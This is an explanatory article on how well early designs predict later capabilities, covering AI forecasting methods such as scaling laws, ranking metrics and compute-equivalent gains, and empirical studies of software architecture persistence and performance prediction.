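# Whether early designs predict the later capabilities of AI and other software systems

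## What it means for an early design to predict a later capability

Most software exists in an early form before it does its intended work. This form may be a written design, a prototype, a small version or, in machine learning, a training run that has just begun. Developers use these early forms to decide which projects to fund, enlarge or drop, and those decisions rely on a link between the early form and the finished system. A *design* here is the set of choices that determine how a system works, apart from its detailed code, size and training. A *capability* is something the system can do, measured by its success on tasks.

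The link between early designs and later capabilities matters to AI forecasters. Suppose that today's language models, the programs behind chatbots, are early versions of far more capable systems. If early designs are informative, measurements of today's models are evidence about those later systems. If early designs are uninformative, or if developers replace the present design with another, forecasts need some other basis. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how advanced AI may develop, included two forms of this question in its 2020 list of key questions: what types of algorithm advanced AI will use, and what methods are likely to produce it. The group's *List of multipolar research projects*, which came out of a January 2015 workshop, includes the question of what we could infer from contemporary software development if AI software resembles other software. Its *Possible Empirical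 Investigations* proposes studying successive versions of chess programs, or of SAT solvers (programs that decide whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once), to measure how much of their improvement came from better software and how much from faster hardware.

Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, describes two methods that forecasters use. Some extrapolate from what AI systems can do now and how fast that has changed. Others reason from first principles, such as the computing power of the human brain or the supply of training data for a task. Erdil thinks extrapolation is often more reliable for predicting how fast AI will improve at tasks it can already do at some minimal level, but much less reliable than first-principles reasoning for tasks it cannot do at all.

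### Level, ranking and new kinds of task

The claim that early designs predict later capabilities conflates three claims, and a person can accept any one of them while rejecting the others.

A *level prediction* is a forecast of how well one system will perform, such as that a finished model will answer 70% of the test questions correctly. A *ranking prediction* is a forecast of which of several designs will perform best. An engineer choosing between two sets of training data needs only a ranking, not levels. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) test the two kinds of prediction separately on language models. To test rankings, they check whether the order of two small models matches the order of two large ones. To test levels, they fit a formula to several small models and extend it to a large one.

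Neither experiment tests the remaining claim, that an early system shows which new kinds of task its successors will handle. Erdil gives cases in which forecasters got this wrong. In an influential 2013 paper on which jobs computers could take over, Frey and Osborne wrote that a computer's abilities ultimately depend on a programmer's ability to write down a procedure for every contingency. Within a decade, systems that learn from examples had shown this to be wrong. Between 2012 and 2019 the most successful systems were good at prediction from labelled examples, and some economists concluded that AI would amount to cheap prediction. Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could and could not do has no entry for programming, mathematics, reading comprehension or image generation. Erdil chose these cases to make his point and doesn't count the extrapolations that held up, so the cases show that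 such forecasts can fail badly but not how often they do.

Even when the method stays the same, an early design can predict how well a later system performs overall without predicting which tasks it can do. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) describes it as paradoxical that large models' average error over a broad body of data is predictable while their specific capabilities are not.

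### Some terms from machine learning

A *neural network* is a program made of layers of simple processing units, joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths, and some similar numbers, are the network's *parameters*. The network learns from data through an algorithm that adjusts the parameters slightly when the network makes a mistake in training. The *architecture* is the arrangement of the units and the routes by which information passes between them. (In ordinary software, the word means the main components and their connections.) According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), most leading general-purpose models share one architecture, the *transformer*. It dates from 2017 and has an "attention" mechanism that helps the model focus on the parts of the input that matter most. *Hyperparameters* are settings that developers choose before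 training, such as the learning rate, which governs how far each correction moves the parameters.

Training has two main stages. In *pretraining*, the model trains on a vast and varied body of data over weeks or months. *Post-training* then adapts the model for use, for example by further training on selected examples (fine-tuning) or by rewarding good answers (reinforcement learning). Bengio and colleagues report that earlier improvements came largely from bigger models, more data and more computing power in pretraining, but that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used. This matters for prediction because many small-scale experiments test only pretraining.

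The *loss* is a model's average prediction error on text or other data; lower is better. For language models it is usually the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token (a word or piece of a word) that in fact came next. A model that gave the right token a probability of one half incurs a loss of 0.69 on it, and one that gave it a tenth incurs 2.30. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and the usual score is the share of correct ones. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, counted in FLOP. Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, use the common approximation

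FLOP = 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. Their largest models have about 1 billion parameters and train on 100 billion tokens, which comes to about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Since they give every model 100 tokens per parameter, compute grows with the square of the model's size, and a model of 150 million parameters takes only a little over 2% as much. Hence the appeal of small experiments, and of *scaling laws*, the fitted formulas that relate loss to model size, data or training compute.

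Compute also provides a unit for comparing different kinds of improvements. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) defines a method's *compute-equivalent gain* as *C*′/*C*, where *C* is the training compute of a model that the method is applied to and *C*′ is the estimated training compute that a model without the method would need to perform as well. A method that helps as much as a fivefold increase in training compute therefore has a gain of 5. One of the paper's examples is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and used about 20 times the training compute, on benchmarks for facts, mathematics and dates, so the gain on those benchmarks is above 20.

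Such a figure depends on the task as much as on the method. For InstructGPT, which OpenAI fine-tuned to follow instructions, Davidson and colleagues estimate a gain above 3,900 at following instructions, above 130 on some other language benchmarks, and none on many others. They relied entirely on other people's published results, which often allowed only a lower bound, and they do not place high confidence in any single estimate.

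### What can change between the early system and the late one

The easiest change to handle is an increase in size, where the same design gets more parameters, more data and more compute. In practice, though, developers rarely change size alone. Magnusson and colleagues trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and at each size they used rules of thumb to reset the learning rate and the batch size (the amount of data the model processes between corrections). Otherwise, some models would have done badly only because the settings no longer suited them.

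Those settings are *details*, choices a developer can change without changing how the system works. So are filtering training data and, in ordinary software, speeding up a routine or fixing a bug. A developer can also leave the design in place and put *added parts* around it. Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model such as GPT-5 from a system such as ChatGPT, which joins several models to a chat interface, web access and other components. They use *scaffolding* to mean software around a model that lets it plan ahead and interact with the world. Davidson and colleagues sort improvements made after initial training into tools, prompting, scaffolding, choosing among candidate solutions, and better fine-tuning data. Prompts and fine-tuning data are closer to details, while the others mostly add a part. Most of the improvements they surveyed raised performance on some benchmark as much as a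 more than fivefold increase in training compute would, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. A forecast based on the model alone can therefore be much too low for reasons unrelated to the quality of the model's design.

Finally, developers may replace the *basic design*, as they did when they moved from hand-written rules to networks that learn from examples. That change is why Frey and Osborne's forecast failed.

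Reasoning systems, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, show that the boundaries are not always sharp. Bengio and colleagues attribute them to further training and more computation at the time of use, neither of which changes the architecture under the definitions above. Erdil calls the same development a paradigm shift. Two forecasters could agree on every fact about these systems and still disagree on whether the old design had persisted, so anyone who claims that a design persisted has to specify what persisted.

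A system's score may rise from 40 to 70 through any of these changes or a mixture of them, but evidence about one change does not carry over to another. For example, a researcher who has measured how performance grows with size still does not know what a search engine would add.

### How to score a prediction

Suppose a team tests four designs, A, B, C and D, early and again when they are finished. A forecaster who has seen other systems gain about 30 points between the two tests adds 30 to each early score.

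| Design | Early score | Final score | Forecast | Relative error of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 70 | 70 | 0% |
| B | 35 | 82 | 65 | 21% |
| C | 30 | 60 | 60 | 0% |
| D | 20 | 50 | 50 | 0% |

The usual measure for level predictions is *relative error*, the gap between the forecast and the actual value divided by the actual value. It is 17/82, or about 21%, for B, and averages about 5% over the four designs. The forecast is very good by that standard, but it wrongly ranks A, the early leader, above B, which finished first.

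Researchers compare an early ranking with a final one by counting the pairs of designs that keep their order. *Decision accuracy* is the share of pairs that do. Four designs make six pairs, and only A and B switch places, so decision accuracy here is 5/6, or 83%. Guessing would give 50% on average. *Rank correlation* measures similar agreement on a scale from −1 (complete reversal) to 1 (identical order). One version, Kendall's tau, is the number of matching pairs minus the number of reversed pairs, divided by the total number of pairs. When no scores tie, it equals twice the decision accuracy minus one, so here it is 0.67. Spearman's version uses the differences between each design's early and final ranks, and gives 0.8.

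All of these figures look respectable, but a team that trusted the early test would still have chosen A and lost 12 points. If C and D had changed places instead, decision accuracy would again have been 83%, but the team would have chosen correctly. For a team that can build only one design, the top of the ranking and the number of points a wrong choice would lose therefore matter as well as the average over pairs. A forecast can also rank the designs correctly while getting their scores badly wrong. Predictions of 35, 41, 30 and 25 for the four designs would put them in the right order, even though each prediction would be half the actual score.

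Chance affects both kinds of score. Two training runs with the same settings but different random starting values, or a different order of the data, produce models with slightly different scores. Magnusson and colleagues found that for some sets of training data the standard deviation between such runs was as high as 2 percentage points on most tasks, even for their largest models. If A's true early lead over B is five points and each measured score has a standard deviation of 2 points, a single comparison will wrongly put B ahead about once in 26 tries. With a true lead of one point, it will do so more than a third of the time. For level predictions, Heineman and colleagues conjecture that the fluctuation in the large model's own score limits how small an error any forecast can reliably achieve.

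### The designs that nobody finished

The table gives a final score for every design, which developers rarely have. Large training runs are expensive, so a team commonly tests its options at small scale and trains only one in full. If the team in the example picks A and its score climbs from 40 to 70, the early test will appear to have worked, because the team won't know that B would have reached 82.

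Magnusson and colleagues criticize earlier researchers on the choice of pretraining data for not observing how the rejected options would have performed. Those researchers had supported their methods either with a single impressive large model, built from the option they chose, or with close forecasts for a small number of large models.

This problem is called *survivorship bias*, the error of reasoning only from the cases that lasted long enough to leave a record. Developers seldom keep working on a design that has failed early. A historian who works backwards from today's successful programs will find ancestors with much the same design, but will tend to miss the prototypes that led for a time and then stalled, and the ones that developers abandoned too soon. Early designs therefore look more durable in the record than they were.

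Dropping designs early can also make early rankings look less accurate than they are. If the team finishes only its two early leaders, A and B, the only pair it can check is the one whose order reversed, so the measured decision accuracy is zero. The measurement leaves out the easy comparisons with the weak designs that the team dropped.

The remedy is to train every candidate in full, which Magnusson and colleagues did on a modest scale. They trained models on 25 different sets of pretraining data at each of 14 model sizes, with three complete runs for each set at the largest size. The candidates differed only in their data, and the largest models had 1 billion parameters, compared with 32 billion for the largest model that Heineman and colleagues evaluated. To produce a comparably complete record for rival architectures at the size of commercial models, companies would have to pay for many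 full training runs whose results they expected to discard.

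## How much software changes after its first version

Operating systems, databases and code libraries have much longer histories than language models, and many of their developers keep every past version in public archives. Researchers can therefore compare a program's first version with versions from years or decades later. These comparisons measure how much of the design persists, not how well anyone could have used it to forecast the program's capabilities. But a forecast that relies on an early design loses its basis if little of that design remains.

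### Lehman's laws

The study of software evolution began in 1969, when Meir Lehman examined how IBM produced its programs. The company took little notice, as Herraiz, Rodriguez and colleagues (2013) recount in *The Evolution of the Laws of Software Evolution*. In 1974 Lehman stated three "laws of software evolution", based on a single case, the operating system OS/360. He had five by 1978 and published the last revision in 1996.

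The first law, *continuing change*, is that a program in use either keeps changing or becomes less and less useful, until its owners decide that re-creating it would be cheaper. The second, *increasing complexity*, is that continual change makes a large program's structure worse unless developers work to maintain it. Three more laws concern the pace of development: growth regulates itself around steady trends, the rate of activity stays constant, and successive releases contain about the same amount of change. Williams and Carver's *Characterizing Software Architecture Changes* also describes the laws of *continuing growth* (features must keep increasing to satisfy users) and *declining quality*.

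From 1980 Lehman limited the laws to programs that serve some human activity, because the activity changes and people then want different things from the program. He put programs that approximate the solution to a fixed, formally stated problem in a separate class. A chess program fits that description because the rules of chess stay the same, even if its developers come to understand the problem better.

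The laws of continuing change and continuing growth have held up best. Spinellis and Avgeriou (2021), in *Evolution of the Unix System Architecture*, found both over almost five decades of Unix. They also review an earlier study in which Israeli and Feitelson confirmed several of the laws on Linux. The laws about a steady pace have held up less well. Godfrey and Tu found that Linux grew faster than linearly, which is hard to reconcile with each release adding a constant amount of content unless releases also became more frequent. Koch examined 6,000 open-source systems and found linear growth on average, but faster growth in a significant percentage of them. The law of increasing complexity is difficult to test because it exempts programs whose developers work to control complexity. Israeli and Feitelson found that complexity in Linux fell over time, which refutes the law only if nobody was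 doing such work.

Herraiz and colleagues note that most of the reported failures of the laws come from free and open-source software. Derek Jones, on the blog *The Shape of Code*, thinks nobody would give the OS/360 data a second look today. Even where the laws hold, they predict only that a successful first version will gain code and features, not how much it will gain or how much of its structure will remain.

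### Measuring a change in architecture

Written descriptions of a program's architecture often go out of date, so researchers reconstruct the architecture from the code. Le, Behnamghader and colleagues did this in *An Empirical Study of Architectural Change in Open-Source Software Systems* (2015), using a set of tools called ARCADE. For each version of a Java program, ARCADE sorts the classes (the basic units of Java code) into components. To compare two versions, it finds the smallest number of operations that would turn the earlier architecture into the later one. The operations are adding or removing a component, adding or removing a class, and moving a class between components. Adding a class counts as two operations, because the class has to enter the system and then go into a component, and removing one also counts as two.

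A formula converts the count to a similarity score, called *a2a* for "architecture to architecture":

a2a(*A*₁, *A*₂) = (1 − mto(*A*₁, *A*₂) / (aco(*A*₁) + aco(*A*₂))) × 100%

Here mto is the smallest number of operations needed to turn *A*₁ into *A*₂, and aco is the number needed to build an architecture from nothing. Two identical architectures score 100%.

Suppose a small program has six classes, *a* to *f*, and its developers add *g* and *h* in the next version.

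| Component | Classes in version 1 | Classes in version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | *a, b, c, d* | *a, b, c* |
| Display | *e, f* | *d, e, f, g* |
| Network | (does not exist) | *h* |

Building version 1 takes 14 operations (2 for the components and 12 for the classes), and building version 2 takes 19 (3 for the components and 16 for the classes). Changing version 1 into version 2 takes 6 operations, because a developer moves *d* (1), adds *g* (2), creates Network (1) and adds *h* (2). The similarity is 1 − 6/(14 + 19), or 82%.

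The score falls when a program grows, even if developers leave everything old in place. If additions alone make an architecture *k* times as large, measured by the operations needed to build it, the score is 2/(*k* + 1). Doubling the architecture gives 67%, and a tenfold increase gives 18%. But the score is unaffected by rewriting inside a class.

Le and colleagues use another measure, *cluster coverage*, for individual components. They divide the number of classes two components share by the number in the larger component, and treat the two as versions of each other if the result exceeds 67%. They tried several thresholds and kept the one whose results seemed most intuitive. In the example, Storage survives, with three classes out of four in common, but Display does not, with two out of four. Only half of the original components survive, even though the two architectures are 82% similar.

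### Results for 14 open-source systems

Le and colleagues applied these measures to 572 versions of 14 systems from the Apache Software Foundation, including Hadoop, which processes large data sets, and the search library Lucene. The systems had between 150,000 and 800,000 lines of code at their largest. All number their versions the same way. A major version (2.0.0) brings extensive changes and often breaks compatibility, a minor version (2.1.0) adds features, and a patch (2.1.1) mostly fixes bugs.

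The team recovered each architecture by three methods. ACDC groups classes mainly by how they depend on one another. ARC groups them by subject, which it infers from the words in the code. PKG uses the packages, or folders, in which the developers placed the classes. The table gives averages across the systems, in percent.

| Versions compared | Similarity (ACDC / ARC / PKG) | Old components that survive (ACDC / ARC / PKG) |
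|---|---|---|
| Successive patches | 97 / 96 / 98 | 95 / 92 / 98 |
| Successive minor versions | 87 / 84 / 88 | 72 / 72 / 85 |
| Last minor version and the major version after it | 50 / 44 / 46 | 30 / 39 / 36 |
| Start of one major version and start of the next | 30 / 21 / 21 | 6 / 16 / 13 |

A system's existing architecture is a good guide to its architecture one minor release later, but a poor guide across a whole major version, especially for the contents of individual components. Lucene is the extreme case, since by all three methods none of its components survived from one major version to the next, though a little of the overall structure did. Le and colleagues describe Lucene as a catalog of search systems that its developers have added and removed over the years.

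Some of this apparent change is growth. Hadoop went through more than twenty minor versions between 0.1.0 and 1.0.0. By ARC, successive minor versions were 87% similar on average, but the first and last were only 13% similar. ARC also matched 20% of the old components to a component in the new version, but only 2% of the new components to an old one, which implies that the number of components rose roughly tenfold. If Hadoop had grown tenfold with all its old components unchanged, the similarity would still have fallen to 18%, so growth could account for most of the drop. Cluster coverage also counts growth as change, because a component that keeps all its classes and grows by half no longer passes the threshold. The low figures in the table therefore don't show that developers discarded most of the early design.

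The study by Le and colleagues is also biased in the other direction, because it left out major versions that developers had built independently of the earlier ones. It excluded Struts 1, for example, because Struts 2 was developed separately and comparing the two would not have shown gradual change. That was reasonable for the study's purpose, but a forecaster at the time of Struts 1 would have had to allow for the replacement.

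Version numbers are also an unreliable guide to how much software has changed. In Cassandra, a database, two successive minor versions were only 60% similar by ACDC, compared with an average of 80% between successive major versions. In Log4j, a logging tool, two successive test releases of the same version were less than 50% similar by every method, although one would expect the architecture to have settled by then. The team later extended the work to 23 systems and again reported a difference between system-level and component-level change.

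### How far the recovery methods agree

All three methods rank the kinds of release in the same order, with patches changing least and major versions most, but their estimates of how much changes differ widely. Between minor versions of Log4j, an average of 29% of components survived according to ACDC, 56% according to ARC and 69% according to PKG.

Each method can misjudge how much an architecture has changed. The developers of Log4j and Lucene renamed the top-level package when they released a new major version. This didn't change how the software worked, but it made ACDC and PKG report an exceptionally large change. Le and colleagues consider ARC immune to that problem. Yet ARC's similarity scores between major versions of the two systems are also very low, at 3% and 8%, so either the architectures changed a great deal anyway or the renaming also made it harder to match classes. Other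 name changes do affect ARC. In Ivy, which manages the libraries that a program needs, developers renamed classes and variables (for example, URLDownloader became URLHandler), and this contributed to lower ARC scores. PKG can also understate change, because it registers little when developers put many new features into a few existing packages.

The original ACDC program gave different architectures even for identical code, depending on the order in which it read the classes, until the team fixed that order. The ranking of release types holds despite all these problems, so it is more reliable than any of the percentages.

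### How long a line of code lasts

Tracking individual lines of code avoids having to decide what counts as a component. *Software evolution* (Spinellis, Louridas and Kechagia, 2021) followed every line in 89 open-source projects from the commit (a recorded change to the code) that added it to the commit that altered or deleted it. About 30% of the lines were still in place at the end of the study period. The paper accounted for these lines with the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a survival analysis method that treats each one as having lasted at least until then.

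In the typical project, half of the lines were changed or deleted within 2.37 years. This half-life ranged from 1.54 to 4.25 years for the middle half of the projects. The shortest was less than an hour, for HandBrake, whose developers made very large commits, and the longest was ten years, for collectd. Because renaming a variable counts as changing every line that contains it, the researchers repeated the analysis on single words and symbols, and found a typical half-life of 2.93 years.

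A line's risk of change falls as it ages. The researchers modelled the risk at age *t* as

*h*(*t*) = *αλt*^(*α*−1),

where *λ* sets the time scale and *α* determines whether risk rises or falls. If *α* is 1, age makes no difference. For lines of code *α* was below 1 in every project, and its median was 0.52. With that value and a half-life of 2.37 years, about 23% of lines would last ten years. Under a constant risk with the same half-life, only 5% would. A line that has survived its first years is therefore a much better bet than a new one.

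A line's length, indentation, punctuation and similar features are poor predictors of how long it will last. Together they explained less than a tenth of the variation in lifespan in all but three projects. A line's age also doesn't show that it is good code. Spinellis, Louridas and Kechagia suggest that old lines may have survived because they proved their worth, or because developers are afraid to break something that works. The second explanation fits their finding that developers with more experience on a project tend to remove older lines. All 89 projects had at least ten years of history and were still under active development, so the results may not apply to projects that failed early.

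The two data sets give little evidence that components outlast the lines of code inside them. The Cassandra versions in the ARCADE study span only four years, and just 5% to 35% of components survived from the start of one major version to the start of the next, depending on the method. On the typical curve for lines, about 40% remain after four years. The comparison is rough, because a component counts as lost once about a third of its classes differ.

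### Unix from 1970 to 2016

Spinellis and Avgeriou followed Unix from its 1970 prototype for the PDP-7 minicomputer to FreeBSD 11, a descendant released in 2016. Over that time the kernel, the core program that manages the hardware and runs other programs, grew from about 2,500 lines of code to 8.5 million. The researchers compared the source code and manuals of 30 releases and recorded when each major design decision appeared.

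The best evidence of persistence is in the *system calls*, the requests that programs make to the kernel, for instance to open a file. The First Edition of 1971 rewrote the prototype completely for a different processor but kept 18 of its 28 calls. FreeBSD 11, released 45 years later, still has 18 of the First Edition's 34 calls, or 53%. By comparison, about 4% of lines of code would remain after 45 years if the typical curve held for that long, though most of the histories behind the curve are much shorter. Broader decisions have lasted too. Unix still separates the kernel from the commands that use it, arranges files in a tree of directories, and lets programs treat devices as files.

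Spinellis and Avgeriou also report that more than 75% of the elements ever documented in the manuals they studied are in the current one. The survival of the earliest calls is a stricter test, because the 75% figure also counts recent additions, which have had less time to disappear.

Growth helps reconcile the Unix and ARCADE results. If the Unix kernel had kept every original part and only added new ones, and its architecture had grown in proportion to its lines of code, the a2a score between the 1970 and 2016 versions would still be below 0.1%. The two studies also define architecture differently. Le and colleagues looked at how classes are grouped, while Spinellis and Avgeriou looked at decisions about how the system works, which can all stay the same even if a developer regroups every class.

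Still, persistence did not make Unix predictable. Many important design decisions, such as making the system portable between kinds of computer, first appeared in the Seventh Edition of 1979. FreeBSD 10 can run other operating systems as guests on the same machine, which probably no one could have inferred from the system calls of 1971. Important new decisions became rarer as Unix aged, so a forecast from the 1979 design would have had a firmer basis than one from the prototype. Unix is also a single case, and researchers chose it because it lasted and was influential, so the evidence is subject to survivorship bias.

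### Why some early choices persist

An early choice is hard to reverse once other software depends on it. Compiled Unix programs refer to system calls by number, so if FreeBSD's developers renumbered the calls, old programs would stop working. Calls 1 to 10 still do essentially the same jobs as in 1971. Standards make early choices even harder to reverse because they commit several organizations to the same interface.

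Such choices may not have been the best available. To start a new program on Unix, a running program calls *fork* to make a copy of itself, and the copy then calls *exec* to replace its code with the new program's. Spinellis and Avgeriou think Unix uses two calls because *fork* already existed and adding *exec* was easier than writing one call to do both jobs. The two-step method later became part of the POSIX standard and is still in use.

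Larger systems are also harder to rewrite. In 1973 the small Unix team introduced pipes, which feed one program's output into another, and converted most of the system's utilities overnight. Spinellis and Avgeriou judge that a comparable change would be orders of magnitude harder in a modern system.

Developers can remove code once nothing depends on it. Device drivers, which let the kernel operate particular pieces of hardware, have changed very rapidly in Unix because nobody uses punched-card readers any more. To predict which parts of an early design will last, a forecaster should therefore ask what will come to depend on each part, and whether the developers will control both that part and whatever depends on it.

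### Erosion and redesign

A program can depart from its intended architecture, which Li, Liang and colleagues (2021) call *architecture erosion* in *Understanding Architecture Erosion*. They analysed 80 online discussions and questioned 13 practitioners, who blamed technical causes but also, to a large extent, non-technical ones. The sample is small, and the researchers found these people through discussions of erosion, so it can't be used to estimate how common the problem is. Williams and Carver cite a stronger case, in which Eick and colleagues found that a 15-year-old system had become much harder to change, partly because developers had violated its original design. The first design document for such a system is a misleading description of the later program.

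Software does not inevitably erode as it changes. In Unix, the average complexity of a function, measured by the number of independent paths through it, rose steeply in the early decades and then gradually declined. Spinellis and Avgeriou attribute the decline to developers writing better new code and reworking old code.

Developers can also change the structure deliberately, as they did with the web browser Mozilla. MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin compared the *modularity* of Linux with that of Mozilla's first version and a later one. Modularity is the degree to which developers can change one part of a program without affecting the others. According to Spinellis and Avgeriou, the three researchers found that Mozilla was less modular than Linux at first but more modular within a few years. Ranking the two programs by modularity at Mozilla's first release would therefore not have predicted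 their ranking a few years later.

Mozilla's history counts against the idea that a program is stuck with its early internal structure. It challenges the Unix evidence less, because the Unix choices that lasted longest were the ones that outside programs relied on. Modularity concerns the connections within a program, where the same developers can usually change both ends.

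## Predicting speed and cost from a software design

A program can keep its design and still turn out too slow. IBM tested its information system for the 1996 Olympic Games with 150 users, but it collapsed when 1,000 people used it during the Games, as Martens recounts in *Empirical Validation of the Model-driven Performance Prediction Approach Palladio* (2007). Problems like this often lie in the architecture, so developers who find them late may have to rewrite major parts of the program. O'Reilly's *How Much Architecting Is Enough?* cites 1970s reports from IBM, Bell Labs and others that changing a large system after delivery cost about 100 times as much as making the change while developers were still settling the requirements.

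Engineers have therefore looked for ways to calculate a program's speed from its design, before anyone writes the code. Speed is only one aspect of what a system can do, but an explicit theory links it to the design, so engineers can see where a forecast goes wrong.

### From a design to a response time

A performance model starts with the program's components and the work each one does for a single request, such as 5 ms of processor time and two reads from disk. Developers then add how many requests they expect each second and of what kinds. A tool converts this description into a *queueing network*, in which requests wait in line whenever the processor, disk or network link they need is busy. The tool then solves the network's equations or simulates the requests one by one to predict the *response time* (how long a request takes, including waiting), the *throughput* (how many requests the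 system completes per second) and the *utilisation* (the share of time that each processor, disk or link is busy). Several methods follow this procedure, according to Martens, Becker and colleagues in *An Empirical Investigation of the Effort of Creating Reusable, Component-Based Models*.

The simplest network has one processor. Requests arrive at random at an average rate λ, and each needs the processor for an average time *S*, so the utilisation is *U* = λ*S*. Suppose that service times follow the exponential distribution, the usual assumption in simple queueing theory. A new request then waits an average of *S* for each of the *N* requests already present, and takes another *S* itself:

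*R* = *S* + *NS*

The average number of requests present equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time each one stays, so *N* = λ*R*. Substituting gives *R* = *S* + *UR*, and therefore

*R* = *S*/(1 − *U*).

Suppose the designers estimate a service time of 20 ms, but the finished program needs 22 ms.

| Requests per second | Utilisation, forecast and actual | Forecast response time | Actual response time | Actual ÷ forecast |
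|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.20, 0.22 | 25 ms | 28 ms | 1.1 |
| 30 | 0.60, 0.66 | 50 ms | 65 ms | 1.3 |
| 40 | 0.80, 0.88 | 100 ms | 183 ms | 1.8 |
| 45 | 0.90, 0.99 | 200 ms | 2,200 ms | 11 |

The service-time estimate is off by 10% in every row. On a lightly loaded system this hardly matters, but at 45 requests a second it makes the response time eleven times the forecast. At that rate, if the service time were above 22.2 ms, the queue would grow without limit. The error has much less effect on the forecast of the system's maximum throughput, 1/*S*, which is 50 requests a second on the estimate and about 45 in reality.

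Forecasts can rank two designs correctly even when the predicted response times are badly wrong. Suppose a rival design has an estimated service time of 18 ms, which gives a forecast of 95 ms at 45 requests a second. If both service times are actually 10% higher than estimated, the response times are 2,200 ms for the original design and 182 ms for the rival. Both forecasts were too low, the original design's by a factor of eleven, but the rival is still faster. Since *R* always rises with *S*, an error that affects both designs in proportion leaves their order unchanged. An error in only one estimate can reverse the order. If the rival really needed 21 ms and the original design 20 ms, the team would have chosen the slower design.

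### Predictions compared with a working web server

Firus, Koziolek and colleagues, in *Empirische Bewertung von Performanz-Vorhersageverfahren für Software-Architekturen*, compared predictions with measurements of working software. They proposed five changes to an experimental web server:

- a cache, or store of recent results in memory, for fixed pages
- a cache for pages that the server builds from a database
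- handling requests one at a time
- compressing pages before sending them
- spreading the work over two machines.

Thirty-one computer science students assessed the changes without seeing any code. Twenty-four were trained in performance prediction and used one of three methods, with eight students per method. The other seven relied on intuition. The researchers then built and timed all five versions, so they had final results even for the designs that a development team would have rejected.

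Students using a method called Capacity Planning forecast response time most accurately. The typical error was about three times as large with Software Performance Engineering (SPE), and more than forty times as large with umlPSI, which simulates the design from fewer inputs. But the researchers gave Capacity Planning users a log of processor, disk and network times based on measurements of a prototype, which a team with only a design would lack. The other students had to estimate such values. Even the Capacity Planning forecasts were visibly off for compression, where the students had to guess how much the pages would shrink.

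The compression version was fastest, and the other four were so close that the researchers treated them as tied. With those four counted as tied, students using SPE or Capacity Planning made few ranking errors, although many could not model the version that handled requests one at a time. Students using umlPSI often ranked one of the slower designs first. SPE is the most relevant case for early design because its users ranked the designs well from estimates that were too rough to predict response times closely. However, the test was easy because only one design was clearly faster than the others.

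It was still hard to judge by intuition. Four of the seven untrained students chose the database cache, and three chose compression, which would save more time. The server's users had slow connections of 64 kilobits per second, so an average page of 5 kilobytes took about 0.6 seconds to send. Halving its size through compression would save 0.3 seconds. The database cache would avoid a half-second query only one time in five, saving an average of 0.1 seconds on pages that needed the query. Firus and colleagues acknowledge that seven people are too few to support a general conclusion about intuition.

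### The accuracy of Palladio models

Palladio, a later method developed by a group that included Becker and Koziolek, describes each component separately, whereas SPE describes the main steps of a whole task. A Palladio component description doesn't specify how fast the hardware and the other components will be, so developers can reuse it in another system.

Martens had 19 computer science students apply both methods. They modelled a web server and a store for music files, each in its original form and with five alternative designs. Half the group began with Palladio and half with SPE, then they swapped methods for the other system. The table gives the average difference between the students' predicted response times and those from a reference model that served as the sample solution.

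| System and workload | Palladio | SPE |
|---|---|---|
| Music store, one user | 4.7% | 11.4% |
| Music store, many users | 6.8% | 10.2% |
| Web server, one user | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| Web server, many users | 10.7% | 9.2% |
| Average | 6.9% | 8.3% |

These figures do not measure the error of a forecast made at design time, because no one measured a running system and the task description supplied the performance values that a real design team would have to estimate. In the queueing example above, everyone could start from 20 ms, agree on 200 ms, and be wrong by a factor of eleven. The experimenters also checked each model against the reference model and made students correct those that differed too much from it, which limited how large the errors could be. Martens states that the purpose was to find out whether trained people could apply the methods, not whether the predictions were accurate.

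Palladio also predicts how response times vary between requests. In a standard statistical test, about three quarters of the students' predicted distributions differed from the reference. Martens cautions that the test used thousands of simulated requests, so it could have detected even small differences.

The students also ranked four of the alternatives for each system. When they guessed before building any models, they picked the best one about a third of the time, compared with 25% by chance. With SPE they picked it in 24 of 30 cases, and with Palladio in 10 of 13. If near-ties count as correct, the figures rise to 29 of 30 and 11 of 13. The Palladio result comes almost entirely from the web server, because only one student ranked every alternative for the music store with Palladio.

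Whether students ranked the designs correctly depended less on the size of the prediction errors than on how much the designs differed in performance. The largest average error in the study was 38%, in SPE predictions for a web server with many users and a second machine. Eight students ranked the alternatives in that case, and seven correctly put that design first. For the music store with one user, the average SPE error was 11%, but just two of seven students identified the best design. It was almost tied with another, so choosing the wrong one of the two would have made little difference.

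The two experiments suggest that performance models are better at ranking clearly different designs than at predicting absolute performance, at least when the inputs are estimates. The evidence comes from students and small systems. The forecasts also took considerable effort. After a semester of training, students who finished the whole task needed an average of about five and a half hours with Palladio and four and a half with SPE, according to Martens and colleagues.

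### Estimates of cost and schedule

Developers also use early designs to estimate how long a program will take to build and what it will cost. The best-known account of the accuracy of these estimates is the *cone of uncertainty*, which Barry Boehm described in his 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*. The range of possible error is widest at the start of a project and narrows as the work proceeds. An estimate made from the initial concept may be four times too high or too low, so a project expected to take 12 months could take anywhere from 3 to 48. *The Mysterious Cone of Uncertainty* describes even this range as a best case.

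The ranges in the cone came from Boehm's judgement, though many readers have taken them for measurements. Construx's *Software Development's Cone of Uncertainty* (2019), for example, describes the vertical axis as the degree of error found in the work of skilled estimators. But Leanpub's *The Cone of Uncertainty* quotes a footnote from the 1981 book in which Boehm writes that the ranges "have been determined subjectively". He intended them as 80% limits, so he expected one project in five to fall outside them. An experienced engineer's judgement is worth something, but the shape of the cone needs separate evidence.

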